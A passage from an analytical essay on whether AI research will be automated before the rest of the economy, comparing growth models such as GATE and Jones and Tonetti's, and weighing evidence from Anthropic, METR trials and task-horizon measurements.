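Epoch AI published a formal model of growth through broad automation in the same month as the essay. *GATE* has a single automation curve, which covers labour tasks in the whole economy. The share of tasks that AI can do is

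f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C / C₀) / log(T / C₀)

Here C is the effective compute in the largest training run, and f₀ is the share of tasks AI can do at the start. C₀ is the effective compute at which that share starts to rise, and T is the effective compute at which it reaches 100 percent. Between C₀ and T, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of percentage points. If AI starts at 10 percent and T is 10,000 times C₀, each tenfold increase adds 22.5 points.

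A company can also get more out of a trained AI by letting it compute for longer on each task. In one of the paper's examples, using 100 times as much computation to run an AI extends its abilities as much as using 10 times as much to train it. This is only worthwhile for tasks valuable enough to cover the extra cost.

Epoch AI's model uses the computing power left over from training to run "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the amount needed to match one person. As in Davidson's model, the tasks left to people limit the economy's total labour input. With the default setting for how easily tasks can substitute for one another, unlimited digital workers could raise that total about 2.5-fold if they did 30 percent of tasks, and nearly sixfold if they did half. This assumes that displaced workers move to the tasks AI can't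 do.

In Davidson's model, investors don't spend heavily on AI until they recognize its potential. *GATE* instead assumes a planner who divides the world's output between consumption, chips, hardware and software research, and other capital to make people as well off as possible over time. The planner foresees full automation and starts investing in it long before AI produces much.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, by comparison, was a $500 billion commitment. The planner spends this much because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by even a few years justifies a very large investment. A chip factory takes roughly two years to build, and the planner is willing to pay extra to build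 it faster.

Economic growth speeds up long before full automation. In the default simulation, it can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent a year when AI can do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of them. World output has recently grown about 3 percent a year.

The same simulation had the world economy growing 23 percent in 2027. The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, found that hard to believe, and Potlogea and Ho themselves call it extremely unlikely. They tried to slow growth in the model by having developers miss out on much of the benefit of their research, making investors doubt that full automation was possible, and stopping displaced workers from moving to other tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

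Some of this speed comes from what the model omits. Epoch AI acknowledges in its announcement of *GATE* that AI in the model can replace people at every task without robots or other extra equipment. The model also includes no delay while employers reorganise their work. But it assumes that technology outside AI never improves, which holds growth down. The simulations are better evidence that the economic route could be powerful than of when it might begin.

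*GATE* can't show that ordinary work is automated first, because AI in the model never does research. Software and hardware improve with research spending, and an AI able to do a researcher's job wouldn't increase the progress each dollar buys. Potlogea and Ho note that software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000 percent. They therefore treat a software intelligence explosion as impossible in the model, and mention that some AI researchers consider the model far too conservative for this reason.

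The AI Futures Model has the opposite gap, since it covers the automation of software research but leaves out the wider economy. Each model describes one route in detail and excludes the other by assumption, so comparing their results provides almost no evidence about which kind of work AI will take over first.

### How the authors have developed the argument

Erdil and Barnett started Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, soon after the essay appeared. The company builds simulated workplaces in which AI can practise jobs. According to Fortune, the company says on its website that the world's wages total about $60 trillion a year. Like Clark, Erdil and Barnett now have a financial interest in their forecast, though founding a company on it also suggests that they believe it.

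Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu refined the claim about the order of automation in *How to fully automate software engineering* (May 2025). They predicted that AI would soon write the vast majority of code without eliminating most engineers' jobs. They pointed out that compilers already write nearly all machine code, yet the number of software engineers has grown. Engineers would spend more time deciding what to build, planning features and coordinating with other teams. Software engineering might therefore be among the first white-collar jobs that AI starts to automate and among the last that it fully automates.

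The prediction about code came true quickly, at least inside AI companies. The prediction about the job being fully automated is harder to test, because software engineering would count as fully automated only when AI could take on nearly every responsibility that a person can handle at a computer. That definition almost guarantees a late date, however much AI has sped up research in the meantime.

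Erdil and colleagues blame the missing skills on a lack of good material for AI to practice on. When they wrote, most simulated workplaces didn't let several AI agents work together, and a standard tool for connecting AI to the chat program Slack couldn't search old messages. Automatic tests couldn't show whether code would be easy to maintain, or whether an agent had understood a customer with only a vague idea of what they wanted. If Erdil and colleagues are right, the order of automation depends partly on which jobs developers simulate first.

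Some of Erdil's doubts about AI are now out of date. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he said that models were "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering tasks on their own, but some researchers now hand all their coding to AI.

His doubts about messier work have held up better. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists complex, real-world tasks among the things models still struggle with. Researchers are trying to measure the problem with experiments, including a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

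If AI can prove famous theorems but still struggles to run a café, Erdil and Barnett are right that reasoning alone isn't enough to replace a person. But running a café is much closer to routine work than to research. The missing skills that they expect to delay the full automation of research would then also be delaying the ordinary jobs they expect AI to take over first, and neither kind of work would be automated much earlier than the other.

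## Growth models in which research and production are automated together

Growth economists tend to expect research and ordinary work to hold each other back. In many of their models, machines take over tasks in both, and the tasks left to people limit total output. One automation curve could then be well ahead of the other without much effect.

This approach is older than today's language models. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats AI as automation that can spread through the production of both goods and ideas. It draws on economist William Baumol's idea of "cost disease". A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, so as manufactured goods get cheaper, haircuts take up a larger share of spending. In the same way, growth may come to depend on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve, even if machines become extremely good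 at the others.

### If machines did everything

If machines did all the work of producing goods, including building more machines, a doubling of productivity would permanently raise the growth rate, whereas it makes people richer only once when production depends on a limited supply of workers. For example, suppose an economy invests 20 percent of its output, owns machines worth two and a half years of output, and loses 5 percent of them to wear each year. Investment adds 8 percent to the stock of machines and wear removes 5 percent, so output grows 3 percent a year. If better technology then doubles what each machine produces, the same investment rate adds 16 percent to the stock, and growth rises to 11 percent. Each further improvement raises the growth rate again, so steady technical progress makes growth accelerate.

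Trammell and Korinek, in a review of economic work on AI, conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, but that fully automating research alone might not. One reason is that research gets harder and somebody has to pay for it. Jones and Tonetti assume that research input must grow by 3 percent for every 1 percent growth in ideas. Machines could supply that input, but the economy paying for them would still depend on a slowly growing human workforce.

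Aghion and colleagues note that growth could explode if AI fully automated both research and production. Two of them, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, have since studied the period before full automation, when people still do some of the tasks.

### Why infinite output on some tasks is not enough

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, total output can't exceed the output of the slowest task. When σ is 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other.

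Take three tasks that matter equally, with outputs a, b and c. If σ is one half, total output is

Y = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

When each task has an output of 1, Y is also 1. If machines raise a to 10, Y rises to 1.43. If they raise a to 1,000, Y is 1.499. If a is infinite, Y is 1.5, because the term 1/a falls to zero but the other two terms don't change.

For any value of σ below 1, infinite output on tasks that account for a share s of GDP multiplies total output by

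(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this formula to all the work a person could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. Doing an infinite amount of this work would raise GDP by less than 20 percent if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer, and by 50 percent if σ is 0.5, but would more than triple GDP if σ is 0.75.

This calculation leaves the other tasks unchanged. In the three-task example, the people who used to do the first task could move to the other two, giving each 50% more workers. If the tasks needed only labour, output would then be 2.25 times its original level with σ at 0.5, or about 1.8 times with σ at 0.3. Davidson's ceilings in the Full Takeoff Model are higher partly because they include this reallocation.

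### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti divide the economy into a fixed list of essential tasks that either people or machines can do. A business switches a task to machines when they become cheaper than people. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines improve faster than people do.

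To measure the gain, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate what share of each task machines did in different decades. By this estimate, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

The rest of the calculation uses official statistics. The contribution of labour to productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year over this period. As machines took over tasks, people could concentrate on fewer of them, and with σ at 0.3 this explains 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percent a year. That leaves slightly less than nothing for people getting better at the tasks they kept. (A graduate today is probably not much better at inverting a matrix by hand than a graduate in 1950.)

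Total factor productivity nevertheless grew 1.2 percent a year. Machines and other capital earned about 35 percent of income, so, to explain this growth, they must have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving at this rate but taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity would not have occurred.

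These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If machines really took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between their rate of improvement and people's falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

The evidence for a low σ is better, though indirect. Many studies have found that capital is a poor substitute for labour. Computers' share of US business income also fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent more recently, even though computers became far more powerful. We would expect this if σ is low, because a task that becomes abundant also becomes cheap. But these estimates are averages for whole industries or the whole economy, and σ could be higher in AI research.

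### A slow explosion

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks. Research uses the same mix of goods and services as the rest of the economy, so the two have the same automation curve. A shortage of kindergarten teachers, for example, would therefore slow the discovery of new algorithms as much as it slowed GDP.

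That makes the model a poor test of which kind of work AI will take over first. Jones and Tonetti's historical figures don't support a single automation curve either. Each year, machines took over about 1.6 percent of the tasks still done by humans in retail, 3.2 percent in software and 4.2 percent in computer manufacturing. The rate in software was rising.

They simulate two rates of progress. In the first simulation, machines improve at the rate seen across private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In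 slides from May 2026, Charles Jones instead puts growth in 2040 at 13 percent.

If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls towards half a percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. But at the historical rate of progress, for about the first 75 years this economy grows at almost the same rate as one that will eventually automate every task.

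Whether growth can explode depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. Above 1, each round of automation and new ideas produces a bigger round, even if the population stays constant. A rough formula for it is

Φ = (0.5 + x / (1 − σ)) / 3

Here x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 is the yearly improvement in people, and 3 is the current growth rate of GDP. Φ is about 1 when x is 1.7 and σ is 0.3, and about 2 when x is 4, as in the computer industry.

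Jones and Tonetti's fuller calculation gives 0.95 for private business, which is too close to 1 to settle much. At that value, growth would climb over a very long time to 19 percent a year without exploding. In their January 2026 draft, σ was 0.5 and Φ was 1.4, so growth eventually exploded. Yet the projected gain in income by 2060 was 19 percent, not far from the 13 percent in the March version. The very long-run forecast is therefore fragile, but the prediction of a slow start holds under a sizeable change in σ, provided machines take over tasks at roughly the historical rate.

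### When AI does nine-tenths of the research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models one field of research at a time, such as cancer drugs or software design. A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money between people and machines. How much AI speeds up the work depends on the share of tasks it does, its productivity on those tasks, and the strength of the bottleneck from the rest. In terms of σ, the speedup compared with people doing everything is

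1 / (f / C^(1 − σ) + 1 − f)^(1 / (1 − σ))

In this formula, f is the share of tasks that AI does, and C is the ratio of AI's output per dollar to people's, averaged over those tasks. The table applies the formula to a field where AI does 90% of the tasks.

| Substitutability (σ) | AI 10 times as productive per dollar | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strictest bottleneck) | 5.3x | 9.2x | 9.9x | 10x |
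| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 6.2x | 17x | 24x | 27x |
| 0.5 | 6.8x | 28x | 61x | 100x |
| 0.67 (implied by Davidson's ceilings) | 7.2x | 39x | 146x | 1,000x |

With unlimited AI, the speedups differ by a factor of a hundred, so you can infer very little from AI doing 90 percent of a field's research unless you also know σ. But when AI is only ten times as productive per dollar as people, the speedup is between five and seven in every row. The dispute about bottlenecks therefore matters only once AI is extremely cheap or extremely good.

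Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a given task. Benjamin Jones makes this idea precise in a model where a small improvement in AI speeds up research in proportion to AI's share of the research budget. If AI accounts for half the budget, making it 1 percent more productive makes research 0.5 percent faster.

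That share falls as AI improves, because the laboratory spends a growing part of its budget on the people who do the last tenth of the work. With σ at 0.5, AI takes 47 percent of the budget when it is 100 times as productive per dollar as people, and 22 percent when it is 1,000 times as productive. At that point, another tenfold improvement in AI would raise the speedup from 61 to 84, while automating half of the remaining human tasks would raise it to 156.

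The last tenth of the work differs between research fields. An economist who wants to use US administrative data needs approval from the Census Bureau and access to a secure data centre. A cancer drug has to go through tests in cells, animals and people. AI research has fewer obstacles of this kind, though experiments still need chips. The formula gives only the immediate speedup, before ideas get harder to find.

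*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies a similar model to AI research, with computing power in place of other capital. It separates AI's efficiency, meaning how much research it produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, from its capability, the share of tasks it can do at all. Models that treat all researchers as interchangeable imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper calls this implausible, which seems right, because even millions of copies of an AI that can't choose a good research direction might not find one.

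### Software, hardware and the rest of the economy

Charles Jones and Tonetti model automation as one process across the whole economy, and Benjamin Jones studies one field at a time. Davidson and colleagues connect several sectors that AI can automate to different degrees. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who can work on both software and chip design. Better chips can run still more of these researchers. Progress in general technology raises output, which pays for further improvements in software and chips.

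A simplified version shows when these gains outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, making growth explosive. Suppose effective compute grows by 1 percent and, for now, that there are no bottlenecks. If AI does a share f of the research in a sector, research input there grows by f percent. Efficiency then grows by r × f percent, where r is the sector's returns to research. If the gains from every sector add up to more than the original 1 percent, each round of growth is bigger than the last.

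This example uses a pessimistic r of 0.8 for software and Davidson's 2023 estimate of 5 for hardware. If AI does all software research and nothing else, a 1 percent increase in effective compute leads to a further 0.8 percent increase, and the process fades. If AI also does 5 percent of hardware research, this adds 5 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, for a total of 1.05 percent, which is just enough for an explosion. If AI instead did 5 percent of the work of producing goods and services, the extra money for chips would add only about 0.05 percent, and the process would still fade.

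If software research can't quite sustain its own acceleration, automating a little chip design could be enough to sustain it. But the high figure for hardware comes from decades of rapid progress in chips and may not last. If r for hardware were 2, AI would have to do 10 percent of hardware research to reach the threshold.

The order of automation therefore matters much more in Davidson and colleagues' model than in Jones and Tonetti's. In Davidson and colleagues' model, AI research can take off while people still do most other work, as long as there is enough progress in the sectors that feed back into AI research.

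The simplified version also leaves out bottlenecks, which are Jones and Tonetti's main concern. With σ below 1, AI that did a fixed 5 percent of hardware research would soon stop helping, because the other 95 percent would limit progress. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

### The speed of automation

The term x/(1 − σ) in Jones and Tonetti's formula suggests that x, the speed at which machines take over the remaining human tasks, matters more to this disagreement than σ, though σ matters too. As long as the automated tasks aren't a bottleneck, this term gives the growth in what a fixed number of people can produce as they concentrate on fewer tasks.

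If machines take over remaining human tasks at the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, output grows by 2.4 percent a year with σ at 0.3 and 5.1 percent with σ at 0.67. That is a big difference for an economy, but neither rate would look like an intelligence explosion. If AI instead took over half of the remaining tasks every year, output would multiply by 2.7 each year with σ at 0.3 and by 8 with σ at 0.67, and it would double even with the strictest bottleneck. At the historical rate, machines need about 40 years to take over that share of tasks.

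Varying σ across its plausible range changes the result by a factor of two or three, whereas the plausible values of x differ by a factor of forty. Seventy years of data on tractors, machine tools and office computers are a reasonable guide to x if AI is one more technology of the same kind, but a poor one if a single AI system can learn many different jobs.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, objects that the data in a later draft by Jones and Tonetti end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. The post predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, largely because its author expects robots to match a typical worker at general labour by around 2030. It also argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links.

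This last point is overstated. Low substitutability would still hold back an economy of machines that ran short of electricity, for example, and the post predicts that energy will become a limit. The forecast for robots also goes far beyond the evidence for it, which includes METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. These measurements mostly cover computer work. But the post is right that a forecast based on the historical rate of automation can't show whether that rate will soon change.

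Charles Jones accepts that the gains could eventually be very large, but thinks they will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. One of his examples is the self-driving car. A car drove itself across the desert to win a US government race in 2005, but more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving.

In their March draft, Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people may keep for decades: comforting a patient with dementia, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. These tasks give us good reason to expect slow GDP growth for a while, but AI companies need very little of this work to improve their algorithms. If the last human tasks in AI research are easier for AI than the last human tasks in the economy, weak links could hold back GDP long after they stop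 holding back AI research.

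## Evidence from inside AI companies

The companies that do AI research are the best place to look for research tasks that still need people. Anthropic has published detailed figures on how its staff use AI and has let outsiders inspect some of its internal data. The company benefits when Claude looks capable, and several of its measurements rely on Claude's judgments.

### Code written by AI

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 paper from Anthropic, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders put the current share at 90 percent or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

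The share of code that Claude writes is weak evidence that research has sped up. Claude could write 80 percent of the code without making anything faster if it wrote the same lines engineers would have typed and took just as long.

Output per engineer is somewhat better evidence. It was flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

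Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, Anthropic would probably have left most of those errors alone, so it probably saved less than four years of work.

Programmers outside AI companies are producing more code too. GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is written, recorded about a billion code changes in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. So the growth in code at AI companies doesn't show that AI research is ahead of other programming.

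### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Suppose a research project takes ten days, five for coding and five for planning experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes about 5.6 days, and the researcher finishes 1.8 times as many projects. If the coding took no time at all, the researcher would still finish only twice as many projects as without AI.

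In this example the researcher also writes only 1.8 times as much code per day, because each project needs the same amount as before. Anthropic's engineers wrote eight times as much, so they must have changed what they write. Some of the new code may be padding, and some may test ideas that people once ignored. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an Anthropic researcher who said people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to code.

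In a July note, Kwa (2026) calculates what the eightfold increase would imply if each new line were as useful as a line from before 2025. Under standard economic assumptions, researchers' output would have more than doubled. For example, if researchers still spend half their time coding, they produce eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else. If code and the other work matter equally and can partly substitute for each other, research output rises to about 2.8 times its previous level (the square root of eight).

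Kwa presents this as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree. One reader of Kwa's note objected that faster coding had let their team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. In that case, the extra code is worth much less per line than the old code.

Researchers' output is also only one input to AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, if computing power stays fixed, software progress rises only with the square root of researchers' output. If software previously supplied half of the growth in effective compute, speeding it up leaves the other half unchanged. The table applies these steps to both versions of the example.

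| When AI makes coding 8 times as fast | Same code needed per project | Half of time still spent coding |
|---|---|---|
| Code written per day | 1.8x | 8x |
| Research output per researcher | 1.8x | 2.8x |
| Pace of software progress | 1.3x | 1.7x |
| Pace of AI progress overall | 1.2x | 1.3x |

By this arithmetic, AI progress could be only 20 to 30 percent faster even with eight times as much code. The speedup would be larger if AI also helped with planning and analysis, which people do alone in the example.

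### What staff believe

Staff estimates have the advantage of covering the whole job. In November 2025, the median estimate among heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic was that it doubled their productivity, according to a forum post by wunan. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with the newer Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was four times as much. In informal polls that October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

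The three polls had different respondents and questions, so they don't form a reliable trend. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a true fourfold gain would make Anthropic's AI as valuable to the company as having staff who worked four times as fast without it, including in meetings and while thinking. Its author thought a gain this large very unlikely.

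Honest survey answers can also mislead. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, because finishing a task sooner doesn't always produce more of what a team cares about. A researcher who makes ten charts in the time one used to take may have needed only two of them. The same month, in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the wording, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

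### Trials and controlled tests

METR had already shown that people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025 it ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly allowed or prohibited the use of AI. The programmers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

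That result was surprising at the time but is now mainly of historical interest. The AI tools of early 2025 produced a lot of code that people had to fix. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes AI agents whose code often passed automated tests but very rarely passed human review. By mid-2026, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was about as good as their own.

METR began a follow-up later in 2025, and by November it covered about 40 developers and 300 tasks, according to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). In February 2026 METR reported that AI now seemed to save time. With AI, tasks took about 18 percent less time for developers from the first trial and 4 percent less for new recruits, though both margins of error included no effect.

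The true gain was probably larger, because developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those were likely the tasks where it helped most. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR now plans to use other methods, such as short, intensive experiments in which people are more likely to follow the rules.

A trial like this measures programming on existing projects, so it can't show how much AI helps with choosing or interpreting experiments. Anthropic runs a test that comes closer to research itself. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times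 as fast.

Those numbers depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as gains in real training. Google DeepMind has reported a much smaller gain in real training. In May 2025 it announced that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had made one important part of the code for training its Gemini models 23 percent faster, which shortened their training time by 1 percent.

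Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing.

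The agents designed every experiment themselves, so this is good evidence that AI can do more than write code. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't work as well on full-size models. Problems that can be scored numerically are also unusually well suited to AI.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from measuring whether AI is improving faster. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, hiring and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not try the unreleased models.

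Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. From October 2025 onward, the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. That margin covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

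With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the doubling, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models.

The unreleased models strengthen the case for lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the public models alone, one could argue there was a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. The internal models released to staff since then make that hard to defend. They also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

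#### How much of it is due to AI?

Progress can speed up for reasons other than automation. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. One Anthropic employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It thinks causes besides AI mattered in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would have run at 1.2 times the old pace. Progress with AI would then be about 1.7 times as fast as without it. This figure is rough, and a little too low if AI was already helping before October 2025.

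The 80 percent is METR's judgement, and outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is believable, but the public still can't examine the evidence on bottlenecks, which matters most for predicting what happens next.

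METR's judgement is more credible than a company's own because METR is independent. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. METR also disclosed that one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

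In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa recounts that METR used figures from the private version of the report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models from mid-July had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold.

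#### How much more productive are researchers?

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, runs the earlier calculation in reverse. If AI doubled the overall pace of progress, software progress would have to be two to three times as fast, because growth in computing power hasn't changed. If researchers and experiments matter equally, researchers' output would have to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that doubling the pace today would require about a tenfold increase in researchers' output.

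METR's estimate is close to the 12-fold average in the staff polls, and far above the two- or threefold gain inferred from the amount of code. Timing could explain part of the difference, since the code figures are from the spring and METR's estimate is for October. AI may also be doing much more of the planning and analysis than the code figures capture.

But Cotra's answer depends heavily on how much AI has sped up software progress. If the speedup were only 50%, the same model would require a little over a twofold gain in researchers' output, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. An acceleration near the bottom of METR's range would therefore fit the code figures without any hidden gain. The agreement with the polls could be chance, since both estimates are rough.

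The acceleration is still much harder to dismiss than it was a year ago. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. AI research is probably being automated now, at least at Anthropic. There is less evidence from its rivals. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that leading developers think self-improving AI is near, but a prediction by the companies building it is weaker evidence than internal data.

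### What people still do

At Anthropic, people still choose which problems to work on, decide which results to trust, and recognise when an approach has failed. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

Automation has also created work for people. Claude now writes code faster than engineers can review it, so review has become a bottleneck. An automated reviewer does some of the reviewing. Anthropic tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Staff also have far more new ideas and tools than time to pursue them, which makes choosing between them more important.

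By Anthropic's published measures, the remaining work is shrinking quickly. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76 percent of sessions in May 2026, up from 26 percent six months earlier. The failure rate fell by about two thirds. At that pace, it would halve roughly every four months. By comparison, Jones and Tonetti estimate that automation has historically removed 1.7 percent of the economy's remaining human tasks per year.

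The comparison is biased in AI's favor because the sessions include only tasks that engineers chose to give Claude. Another copy of Claude also judged which sessions succeeded. Some of the tasks were still hard. In one, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

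Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's choice with the researcher's. It rated the model's choice better in 51 percent of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

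These were moments when people had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. Claude could therefore be useful for catching mistakes well before it could replace the person making the decisions. The test also covers only steps within a project, not the choice of project.

Anthropic argues that research could speed up a great deal even if AI never learns to set research directions, which it expects to be a single-digit percentage of the work. By Davidson's low-gain rule, if people did only 8 percent of the work they used to do, each researcher could get through about 12 times as much, as long as experiments didn't slow them down.

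*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that the abilities AI needs for research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic's own task-based tests had begun to reach their ceiling by August, so they no longer registered every improvement.

Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that AI will learn to choose research directions about as quickly as it learned to carry out research. AI may learn to choose directions more slowly, because that skill is harder for it to practise.

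## Evidence from other occupations

Claude's growing share of the work at Anthropic doesn't show that AI research is being automated ahead of other work, since AI might be taking over other jobs just as fast. Few tests include AI research, so the best comparison available is between software work and other work people do at a computer.

Software could be ahead of other occupations in three ways. AI may be better at software work, employers may use AI more for it, or more people in it may already have lost their jobs to AI. An occupation can be ahead on one of these measures and behind on another.

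### Task length as a common scale

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares AI time horizons across several kinds of work. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the AI completes 50% of the time. METR calculated horizons from nine existing tests, using a separate method for driving.

| Kind of work | Time horizon in early 2025 | Time for the horizon to double |
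|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's system) | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

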